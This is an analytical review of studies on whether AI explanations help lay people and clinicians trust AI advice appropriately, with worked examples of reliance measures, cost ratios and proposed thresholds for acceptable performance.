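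A study of predictive policing found no benefit from any of three kinds of explanation. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 180 lay people to decide where to send police patrols. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a hotspot on a map. They then saw the AI's choice and could change their own. The AI was right in four rounds. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw text, a visual display or both. The explanations covered factors such as past crime, geography and weather, and gave the AI's confidence level.

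The researchers used four measures of trust, including the binary test, the share of rounds in which people switched to the AI's choice, and the share in which they ended up agreeing with it. The type of explanation did not significantly affect any of these measures. On average, participants chose the right hotspot in about three of eight rounds. They still rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation.

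The study also included 12 retired Dutch police officers. Those who saw both text and visuals reported more trust than the rest (61 versus 41 on a scale from −100 to 100) but did not make better decisions. With only about three officers in each group, this is weak evidence at most. The lay results are more informative, but the task was unusual because nobody can know for certain where a patrol would have done the most good. The researchers decided themselves which answers counted as correct, so even a careful participant may have been unable to tell from an explanation that the AI was wrong.

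### Whether users can check the explanation

In the best-known account of why results conflict, Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely help unless users can verify the answer. For example, if a program labels 391 as not prime and gives the explanation that 17 × 23 = 391, anyone can do the multiplication and be certain. But when the program labels a car as overpriced and gives high mileage for its age as the reason, a buyer can confirm the mileage and still not know what the car is worth.

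Differences in how much people could check explain several of the results. An explanation of an LSAT answer refers to an argument printed on the page, so readers can check whether the argument has the flaw the explanation describes. Mishra and colleagues think their explanations failed to improve error detection because the explanations described how the AI had reached its advice and added no evidence about the car. The policing explanations gave people even less to check, since the crime data behind them were hypothetical.

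The other results fit less well. Hunsicker and colleagues' participants had the CV in front of them and could have checked every bar in the chart, yet the charts led them towards the errors. The solution to a RAVEN puzzle is also easy to check in principle, because a stated rule either fits the shapes or doesn't, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a written rule back into shapes takes too much effort. Explanations may therefore help only when people can check the answer, but that is not enough, because people also have to make the effort.

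Users have little reason to check if errors are rare or if nothing depends on the answer. Suppose that advice is right with probability p, that checking would turn a wrong answer into a right one with probability q, that a right answer is worth v, and that checking costs k in effort. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − p)qv > k

In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 40% of the predictions were wrong and each right answer earned 10 shekels. If checking corrected half of the errors, it would earn participants an average of 2 shekels per prediction. With an AI that was 95% accurate, it would earn them only a quarter of a shekel. In the used-car experiment, participants earned the same whatever they answered, so their only reason to check was a wish to do well. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports research in which changing the effort and benefits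 of engaging with explanations could reduce over-reliance. In the policing study, twelve participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

Payment can't fully account for the results, however, because Cohen and colleagues paid the same amount for both types of question and written explanations helped only with the LSAT. The idea that explanations help when people can check them also becomes circular if researchers decide that an explanation was checkable only after seeing that it helped, because it will then fit any result. Researchers could avoid this by first giving a separate group the predictions and explanations, asking them to work out which predictions were wrong, and recording how long it took. If the idea is right, explanations should help most in tasks where this group was quick and accurate.

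### Task difficulty, type of explanation and choice of measure

People are most likely to follow wrong advice when a task is hard, which is also when they are least able to check it. In experiments with lay users, Zhang found that they were particularly prone to over-rely on the AI when decisions were challenging and after repeated use, and that common feature-based explanations did not solve the problem. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, among participants who disagreed with the AI, those most confident in their own answer adopted the AI's answer 36% of the time, while those least confident adopted it 82% of the time.

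Differences in question difficulty complicate comparisons between studies, because researchers often deliberately choose hard questions. Cohen and colleagues did so to give people a reason to consider the AI's advice, and reused puzzles that most participants in their first experiment had got wrong. An explanation that helps with moderately hard questions could fail to help with these. On very easy questions, no explanation could help much, because people would notice the AI's errors anyway.

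Explanations also differ in whether they give users reason to doubt the prediction. Spillner and colleagues' system always showed the three features that best supported its prediction, so users saw the best available case even for a wrong prediction. For the RAVEN puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked Claude to explain only the answer it chose. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two about every possible answer, which let students compare the case for the AI's choice with the case for the alternatives. The LSAT explanations resemble the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, which may partly explain why they worked. Cohen and colleagues can't isolate the cause, because their two experiments also differed in model and type of problem.

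The content of an explanation can make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted task-relevant information. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. This is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical hypothesis, since an explanation that reduces acceptance can't simply be signalling competence. It doesn't support the hopeful hypothesis either, because people became warier of good and bad advice alike.

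Explanations that disclose weaknesses may do better. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 people estimate the calories in plates of food, choosing each time whether to rely on themselves or on an AI. Explanations that disclosed possible biases in the data or algorithm led to appropriate trust more often than explanations that were honest about the AI's abilities or that described how it reached its decision. The honest explanations were better at building and restoring people's reported trust.

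Their definition of appropriate trust is stricter than the binary test. A person has to judge correctly whether they or the AI is better at the task, and then rely on whichever is better. The policing study used a version of the same measure and found no effect, so the choice of measure can't explain why the two studies' results differ. The difference more likely comes from the task or the content of the explanations.

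In other cases the choice of measure affects the conclusion. Explanations helped the car buyers make more right decisions, but didn't help them reject wrong advice. Ratings of usefulness alone would have favoured visual explanations in the policing study. Instead of measuring decisions, some researchers ask people to predict what the AI will recommend after reading its explanation, but a person who can do this may still not know whether the recommendation is right. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) compared this prediction task with real decisions about nutrition, using the same explanations, and warned that results from such tasks can be misleading.

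## Whether explanations help clinicians

If explanations help mainly when users can check the answer, clinicians should benefit from them more than lay people. A radiologist who sees a box around a supposed lung nodule, for example, can look at that part of the X-ray and judge whether it is really a blood vessel. Clinicians can also often make the diagnosis themselves, so they have a serious alternative to the AI's advice.

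Clinical experiments are harder to score than experiments with lay people. Missing a cancer usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan, so counting correct decisions can be misleading. Experimenters also can't always be sure which advice was correct, because specialists may disagree about a case or the disease may only become obvious years later.

### What the reviews found

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles for *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) included 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, each with at least 30 participants. Of these, 19 examined explanations. The table shows how many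 studies reported each result.

| Review and outcome | Rose | No effect | Fell | Depended on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues: trust | 5 | 3 | – | 2 |
| Jackson and colleagues: trust and similar attitudes | 4 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Jackson and colleagues: performance with AI | 5 | 6 | 2 | – |

The positive results in the earlier review are fairly weak evidence. One of the five studies asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations made them trust an algorithm more, and in another, 70% of pathologists agreed that their trust had increased. These opinions don't show that explanations led to better decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies.

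Jackson and colleagues write in their summary that explanations increased clinicians' trust, but their own counts are almost evenly split. A fall in trust can also be a good result. In two of the three studies where trust fell, it fell when the explanation accompanied incorrect advice.

Jackson and colleagues also found three studies in which explanations made clinicians do worse when the AI was wrong, because the clinicians accepted more of its errors. Two of these were among the five in which explanations improved performance overall. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues had a similar pattern. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for appropriate trust instead of more trust or more acceptance.

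Few studies have measured whether clinicians' trust in AI is appropriate. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Forty-one of the 57 used self-reports and 17 observed behaviour, but only six used a measure of calibration, such as the rate of appropriate trust. Eleven reported that clinicians' trust was in line with the AI's competence.

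Even a count of eleven may be too high. At least five of these studies must have judged the match without a calibration measure, and two are literature reviews, although Strong and colleagues meant to include only primary research. Two others also appear among the studies that found over-reliance. Most of the other 46 studies did not test whether clinicians trusted AI appropriately, so the figure of 11 in 57 doesn't mean that trust was inappropriate in the rest.

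### Experiments with correct and incorrect advice

One of the studies that appears on both lists is a 2023 experiment by Naiseh and colleagues, in which 41 medical practitioners checked chemotherapy prescriptions. Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, describes the set-up. Participants opened a patient's profile in a mock-up of a familiar hospital tool, saw the AI's recommendation to confirm or reject the prescription, and made their own decision. Some recommendations were wrong. The AI gave no explanation or one of four kinds:

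- a local explanation, which gave the reasons for this recommendation
- a global explanation, which described the AI's general logic
- similar past cases
- a counterfactual, which described what would have changed the recommendation

Participants found the similar cases and counterfactuals easiest to understand. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect ones. Strong and colleagues report that explanations increased the share of recommendations that participants rightly accepted or rejected. Both findings can be true if most of the extra recommendations that participants accepted were correct.

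*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. One kind, local explanations, consisted of boxes around the abnormal regions. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 emergency or internal medicine physicians. According to *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, a summary of the study, each participant read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice.

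The researchers measured "simple trust", which is based on how quickly physicians sided with or against the advice. Simple trust was higher with local explanations than with global ones, whether the advice was right or wrong. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), but it is a reason to be cautious about the idea that explanations help when users can check them, since a box on an X-ray is about as easy to check as an explanation can be. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on physicians' confidence or on how useful they found the AI, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the difference.

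*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest favourable result. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy images, was 79.1% with an AI that gave no explanations and 83.8% with one that did. Allowing for the margin of error, the true gain was between about one and eight percentage points.

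Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If this is the share of diseased images that radiologists caught, the whole gain came from healthy images, and radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of these with explanations and 68% without. The explanations would then have spared patients some unnecessary follow-up but not helped radiologists catch more disease.

### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

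Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested how well clinicians can separate right advice from wrong. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short descriptions of invented patients, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, correct in ten cases and deliberately wrong in eleven. Participants accepted 83.5% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.98. They also rated their trust in each recommendation before learning whether it was correct, and trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

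These participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody verified their qualifications. Specialists may behave differently. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice but relied little on either.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its diagnosis in 79.2% of these. Of the diagnoses they switched to, 95.9% were correct. The published counts imply that, when clinicians disagreed with the AI, they accepted at least 84% of its correct diagnoses and between 13% and 33% of its wrong ones. Their relative self-reliance, the share of correct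 first answers they kept despite wrong advice, was about 70%. They resisted wrong advice about as often as participants in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, but accepted far more of the correct advice.

After seeing the AI's advice, the ear clinicians abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, including 33 where the AI had agreed with them. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance do not count these 33 errors. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer), found that experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct decision to an incorrect one even though the AI's suggestion was correct. Perhaps they changed their minds on a second look.

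Clinicians can also make the same mistake as an AI without copying it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) measured how often this happens by running the AI in some consultations without showing physicians its suggestions. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for physicians who did not see it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If it is real, seeing the suggestion accounts for fewer than a third of the matching errors among physicians who saw it.

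### Whether expertise protects against wrong advice

Experts seem to gain less from AI, but the evidence is mixed. Among the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice in two studies. In another, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

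Expertise also affects who benefits from explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from emergency and internal medicine. Marking the X-ray to show the basis for the advice improved the non-radiologists' accuracy (p = 0.042) but had no significant effect on the radiologists' accuracy (p = 0.12). These p-values don't establish that the groups differed, because the radiologists may have gained almost as much. By contrast, in a study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain, perhaps because only experts knew enough to settle a doubtful case.

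More experienced clinicians overrule AI more often, but not always for good reason. When the ear clinicians disagreed with the AI, professors rejected its diagnosis in 34% of cases and senior residents in 16%. After rejecting it, the professors were right 42% of the time and the senior residents 47%. Junior residents rejected it in 20% of cases and were right in only eight of those 48. An explanation that made the professors more willing to accept the AI's advice might have improved their diagnoses, whereas the junior residents mainly needed help deciding which advice to reject.

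### When the correct answer is uncertain

All of these acceptance rates depend on someone's judgment of which advice was correct. Choudhury and colleagues had ChatGPT draft their cases from a 2010 medical textbook, then checked the diagnoses against the book and had one physician approve them. This probably works for common illnesses with typical symptoms, but many real cases are less clear.

Even a small error rate in the reference diagnoses can make good judgement look like over-reliance. Suppose an AI chooses between two diagnoses and is right for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor accepts all 90 correct predictions and rejects all ten wrong ones. The experimenters compare the doctor's decisions with a reference diagnosis that is wrong for a random 5% of patients.

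| | Reference marks the prediction correct | Reference marks the prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts (90 correct predictions) | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| Doctor rejects (10 wrong predictions) | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The experimenters would count 14 wrong predictions and conclude that the doctor had accepted 4.5 of them, or 32%, even though the doctor made no mistakes. If the AI had been right only half the time, the doctor would have seemed to accept just 5% of the wrong predictions with the same reference. The problem is worst for accurate systems because they make few real errors, so errors in the reference account for a larger share of the predictions counted as wrong.

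Experimenters can't rely on specialists' confidence alone. In Cabitza and colleagues' study of knee images, which Rosenbacke and colleagues include, 13 radiologists' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Excluding cases on which specialists disagree would make the reference standard more reliable, but clinicians are most likely to want advice on those cases.

Some predictions can only be checked much later. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. Clinicians saw a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second window, and usually agreed with the system. For one infant, the system predicted a 76% risk, above its 35% cut-off, but the clinicians judged the risk to be low. The development team took this as a sign that the graph let clinicians compare the prediction with their own judgement, and so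 allowed them to trust the system.

The disagreement shows that the clinicians weren't following the system blindly. Whether they were right to overrule it depends on whether the child turned out to have cerebral palsy. Even that outcome would be weak evidence from a single case, because a child with a 76% risk still has about a one in four chance of not having the condition.

Treatment can also hide whether a prediction was correct. If a system correctly warns that a patient is developing sepsis and the doctor gives antibiotics early, the patient may recover before the diagnosis is certain, and the record will show a false alarm. A treatment decision may also have several acceptable answers. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive care clinicians often accepted parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others or delayed acting on it. An experiment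 that only lets clinicians accept or reject the advice can't record partial acceptance or delay.

One way to reduce the problem is to test advice that nearly everyone would consider dangerous, because specialists who disagree about the best dose of a drug can still agree that some doses are unsafe. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) did this with physicians in a simulated intensive care unit in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one. This method shows whether clinicians catch serious errors, but not whether they would notice advice that was slightly worse than the alternatives.

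### How clinicians check advice in practice

Interviews can show why explanations so often fail to expose errors. In *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) asked 16 doctors and pharmacists from British oncology departments to think aloud as they checked ten prescriptions with an AI's help. An outside medical expert had judged some of the AI's recommendations to be wrong. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation and counted a problem only if it occurred with all five.

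According to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the researchers found two main problems. Participants sometimes skipped the explanation because it slowed them down or seemed redundant, too complex or irrelevant. They also misapplied explanations, either by misunderstanding them or by using them only to confirm what they already thought. Making the explanation more faithful to the model is unlikely to fix either problem. The researchers therefore worked with eight more clinicians on the screen's design, and proposed measures such as making users confirm a decision before it takes effect.

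*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists in Thailand. Several described a more careful routine, in which they examine the X-ray, form a preliminary diagnosis, look at the AI's output, and then return to the X-ray to compare the two. They had also learned which mistakes the AI tends to make, such as taking nipple shadows or heart monitor leads for disease, and rechecked those findings. All 11 had used such systems daily for four years, which gave them far more opportunity to learn a system's weaknesses than participants get in an experiment with eight or 16 cases.

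One radiologist said of the AI, "If it flags the same area which I'm concerned about, then we're done." This routine resembles the two-step design and, like it, misses errors that the radiologist and the AI both make.

Some clinicians also described being persuaded by explanations. A radiologist said that an explanation "makes it look more trustworthy", which is close to what the sceptical hypothesis predicts. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), a senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them reconsider their own view, which helps only if the AI is right. The ten radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) considered explanations useful for confirming or challenging an AI's assessment of lung cancer. Their ratings show that they wanted to use explanations this way, but don't show that they caught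 more errors.

Interviews can't establish how often clinicians trust AI appropriately. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong didn't show participants any AI output, so there were no decisions to compare with a correct answer. They also recruited only radiologists with at least three years' experience of using AI, which would exclude anyone who had tried it and soon given up. Participants may also describe their best practice rather than their usual practice. For example, a radiologist who reads about 30 chest X-rays a day may not always take a second look.

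Most interviewees, who included ten AI experts, thought that clinicians trust AI too little more often than too much. Participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues more often trusted it too much, accepting 374 wrong recommendations and rejecting only 112 correct ones, but more than half of that AI's recommendations were wrong. If participants accepted advice at the same rates from an AI that was 90% accurate, then out of every 100 recommendations they would reject about 15 correct ones and accept only five wrong ones. Clinicians who work with accurate systems could therefore see far more under-reliance than over-reliance, even if they and their colleagues would accept half of all wrong advice.

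Researchers can test what clinicians say about checking by recording where they look. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) argues for this method on the grounds that neither trust ratings nor final decisions show whether someone went back to the image. In the intensive care simulation, physicians looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but they looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. They apparently noticed that something was wrong but did not turn to the explanation to find out what.

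## How much appropriate trust is enough

In an experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians accepted 83.5% of an AI's correct recommendations and half of its wrong ones. Researchers have no agreed way to decide whether those figures are good enough for a hospital.

In their 2022 review of fifteen surveys, Löfström and colleagues looked for a minimum acceptable score for each of their eleven criteria, including appropriate trust. They found none, and noted that individual researchers decide for themselves when a result is good enough. An experiment can therefore show that one explanation method is better than another even though both are inadequate. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations led to more correct decisions, but participants would still have done better by accepting all of the advice.

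### Two "acceptable" scores

A year later, Löfström described the user precision of 0.61 from the test with six experts as acceptable because it is above 0.5, and the F1 of 0.73 from the same test as acceptable although not high. Löfström doesn't derive either standard.

In the experts' test, half of the predictions were correct, so picking predictions at random would give a precision of about 50%. The experts did better, but they trusted only 18 predictions, so their true precision could be anywhere from about 36% to 83%. If the model were 90% accurate, almost any user would have a precision above 50%. Picking at random would give about 90%, and a user would fall to 50% only by accepting as many wrong predictions as correct ones.

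In the experts' test, the F1 of 0.73 was only slightly better than that from accepting every prediction. With a 90% accurate model, someone could reach 0.73 by accepting 62% of the predictions at random.

Löfström also recommends measuring users' scores before they see explanations, so that researchers can tell whether the explanations changed anything. The example has no such baseline, so the experts' 0.73 could be higher or lower than they would have scored without explanations.

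### One user and several reference points

Suppose a model chooses between two diagnoses for each of 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A user accepts 81 of the correct predictions and 4 of the wrong ones. Rejecting the other 6 wrong predictions gives the user the right diagnosis for those patients, for a total of 87 right decisions. The table compares this user with the reference points that researchers have used or could use. The score without explanations is an assumption.

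| Reference point | Score to beat | User's score | Does the user beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting by coin toss | 50 right | 87 right | Yes |
| Accepting a random 85 predictions | 78 right | 87 right | Yes |
| Total trust, by right decisions | 90 right | 87 right | No |
| Total trust, by F1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | No |
| Total trust, by balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 | Yes |
| The same user without explanations | 82 right | 87 right | Yes |
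| Complementary performance | 90 right, or the user's unaided score if higher | 87 right | No |
| Best attainable decisions | At least 90 right | 87 right | No |

Chance is the easiest of these baselines to beat. The user accepted 85 predictions, and someone who accepted 85 at random would make about 78 right decisions. The user made nine more than that, which shows some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but the patients would still have done better if the user had accepted every prediction.

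Whether the user does better than someone who accepts every prediction depends on the measure. The user makes three fewer right decisions but has a much higher balanced accuracy. Counting right decisions gives every mistake the same weight. Balanced accuracy gives the 10 wrong predictions as much total weight as the 90 correct ones, so accepting one wrong prediction lowers the score as much as rejecting nine correct ones. Researchers who choose between these measures are therefore also choosing how bad it is to accept a wrong prediction compared with rejecting a correct one.

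Only a comparison with the same or similar users working without explanations can show what the explanations contributed. If a user who made 87 right decisions with explanations would have made 82 without them, the explanations added five. If the user would have made 91 without them, accepting 86 correct predictions and 5 wrong ones, the explanations reduced the total by four. This comparison is essential for judging an explanation, but it can't show that the result is good enough, because the explanation may have improved on a very poor starting point.

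### Complementary performance as a pass mark

Schemmer and colleagues propose a definite pass mark. They treat relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) as measures of how appropriate people's reliance is, and call reliance appropriate only if

performance of user with AI > max(performance of user alone, performance of AI alone)

The user with 87 right decisions fails, however good or bad they are alone, because the model gets 90 right. Schemmer and colleagues also express the condition through their two measures. If users never change an answer that the AI agrees with, they need

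RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

where IA is the number of cases in which the user was right at first and the AI wrong, and CA is the number in which the user was wrong at first and the AI right. In the earlier example of 20 cases, the left side is 0.80 × 5 = 4 and the right side is 0.625 × 8 = 5. That user ended up with 13 right answers and the AI had 14.

This inequality tests only whether the user's final answers are more accurate than the AI's. A user who was already more accurate than the AI could satisfy it and still finish with fewer right answers than they started with. To improve on their own unaided score, users also need RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA.

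Participants in the hotel-review experiment did not meet the standard, so Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the participants had not shown appropriate reliance. The standard depended on which reviews the researchers chose. Because the classifier had misclassified half of those reviews, participants only had to do better than their own first answers. On ordinary reviews, they would have had to be right more than 86% of the time.

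If appropriate reliance requires outperforming the AI, no user could achieve it with some systems. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow no pattern. If all of an AI's errors are random and it is more accurate than the user, the user should always follow it. That user would match the AI's accuracy but never exceed it, so their reliance would count as inappropriate even though no other policy would be better. An older definition from automation research, by Wang and colleagues (2008), avoids this result. They considered it appropriate to always rely on automation that is 99% reliable if the person is right half the time.

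*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI frequently do worse than one of the two would alone. Complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone, is a sensible aim for designers, but requiring it would exclude clearly useful systems. A doctor who improves from 75% alone to 87% with a model fails this test if the model alone scores above 87%, even though the patients are much better off.

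### What the user could have achieved

A rational benchmark for users is lower when errors are hard to spot. Suppose a careful user could see that 80 of the 100 predictions each have a 97.5% chance of being right and the other 20 each have a 60% chance. The user in the example may have accepted all of the first 80 and 5 of the other 20, which on average gives 81 correct acceptances and 4 wrong ones.

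If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this user should have accepted the other 15 doubtful predictions too, since each was more likely right than wrong. The best attainable score is then 90, the same as for total trust. The user discriminated well but was too wary. A better explanation of each prediction would have helped only if it added information or made existing information easier to see.

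Suppose instead that the user could have identified ten predictions that were only 30% likely to be right. Rejecting those ten and accepting the rest would give 94 right decisions on average. The same score of 87 is three short of the best in the first situation and seven short in this one. Reporting only the score leaves out this difference.

### Counting the cost of errors

The user's wariness can still pay off if following a wrong prediction does more harm than rejecting a correct one. Let following a wrong prediction cost r times as much as rejecting a correct one. The user follows 4 wrong predictions and rejects 9 correct ones, at a total cost of 4r + 9. Total trust costs 10r. The user does better when

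4r + 9 < 10r

which means r > 1.5. If a missed pneumonia is even twice as harmful as an unnecessary test, the user is preferable to someone who accepts everything.

A hospital could also reject every prediction, for example by sending every patient for the test, at a cost of 90. When r exceeds 20.25, this costs less than relying on the user. The table gives total costs for several values of r. Its last column assumes the 80 safer and 20 doubtful predictions described above.

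| Value of r | Total trust | The user | Rejecting everything | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 90 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 90 | 15 |
| 5 | 50 | 29 | 90 | 22 |
| 9 | 90 | 45 | 90 | 30 |
| 30 | 300 | 129 | 90 | 72 |

When r is 9, the user's total loss is half that of either simple policy, which is three quarters of the possible reduction (45 out of 60). When r is 30, the same user does worse than a hospital that ignores the model.

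More generally, if a model's accuracy is p, and a user accepts a share H of its correct predictions and a share F of its wrong ones, the user does better than total trust when

r > p(1 − H) / [(1 − p)(1 − F)]

and better than rejecting everything when

r < pH / [(1 − p)F]

By these formulas, if the clinicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues behaved the same way with a 90% accurate system, they would do better than both simple policies as long as following a wrong recommendation was between about 3 and 15 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. A hospital only needs to know whether the ratio falls in that range, not its exact value.

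The range moves up as models improve. The user who accepts 90% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones beats total trust at r > 1.5 if the model is 90% accurate, but needs r > 3.2 if it is 95% accurate and r > 16.5 if it is 99% accurate. A score that was good enough for one version of a model may therefore be too low for the next. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) states that the errors of more capable systems are harder to detect because their outputs are more convincing. If so, users would also accept a larger share of those errors.

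Small tests make all of these judgements uncertain. A user who rejects 6 of 10 wrong predictions could have a true rejection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 92 wrong predictions, which a 90% accurate model would produce in about 920 predictions. Any threshold should therefore come with a minimum number of wrong predictions for the test.

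### The case for setting thresholds by task

Schemmer and colleagues argue that the right levels of RAIR and RSR depend on the task and could reflect legal and ethical requirements as well as performance. The cost calculation supports their argument, because the same acceptance rates can be good enough for choosing which patients to test but too risky for choosing which patients to operate on.

The level of appropriate trust people can reach also varies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Raees and Papangelis similarly doubt that the same measures suit tasks of different difficulty and with different stakes for users. A threshold that is easy to reach when errors are obvious could be impossible to reach when they look just like correct predictions.

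Even one system may need different thresholds for different outputs. With the disease alarm described earlier, a doctor who thinks a missed case is more than about five times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up should act on every alarm, although most are false. The system gives no alarm for 9,410 of the 10,000 patients, and only five of those 9,410 have the disease. Following up a patient without an alarm is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than 1,881 times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up, unless the doctor has other reasons to suspect the disease.

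Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that evaluators have neglected these silent cases. They use the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. Under their proposal, a hospital with a sepsis warning system would measure both how often clinicians agree with incorrect alerts and how often they recheck vital signs when the system is silent. A hospital that tested only alerts could meet a strict limit on over-reliance even if its clinicians missed every patient the system missed. They haven't tested the idea, and the alarm example suggests that trusting silence is often reasonable. Still, a threshold should at least specify which outputs it covers.

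Averages can hide the situations in which people most need help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with two AIs to consult. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and the AIs misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. Both rates are close to the ideal of 0%, but the rate of missed opportunities rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled initially correct teams more than 10% of the time. The 1.7% is low partly because it includes cases where the advice was correct and couldn't have misled anyone. These teams would have met a limit of 5% on both overall rates despite these weaknesses.

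Some tasks have no clear right answer from which to calculate a score, so a minimum F1 would be meaningless for them. Ibrahim and colleagues give the examples of asking a language model for relationship advice or career guidance, where users may also adopt part of an answer and ignore the rest. They suggest judging such uses by outcomes, such as whether the user achieved their goal, sometimes measured days or weeks later.

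### The case for a common threshold

The main argument for a common threshold is that researchers who set their own can do so after seeing the results. They can call an F1 of 0.73 "acceptable" because that is the score their users got. Companies that test their own products have an even stronger reason to choose a low threshold. A common threshold would also let a hospital compare two products without repeating both experiments.

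Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulations can't be implemented effectively without precise measures of when and where people over-rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis want researchers to standardise their measures so that results are comparable. Both arguments support common measures, but they don't require a common target score. Doctors measure blood pressure in the same units but set different targets for different patients.

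A common limit on over-reliance alone would be easy to meet in a harmful way, by rejecting every prediction, including correct ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites studies in which contrastive explanations, which explain why the AI chose one answer instead of another, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Researchers already pay more attention to over-reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance as such.

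The most workable compromise is probably a common rule with figures that depend on the task. Before the experiment, researchers would state how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often the model errs in practice. They would then require users with explanations to cause less total harm than they would by accepting every output or rejecting every output, and less than similar users without explanations. A flu classifier and a loan system would need different scores to satisfy this rule. If users can't do better than accepting every output because nobody could recognise the errors, the rule correctly implies that the explanations aren't needed for these decisions, although they may have other uses.

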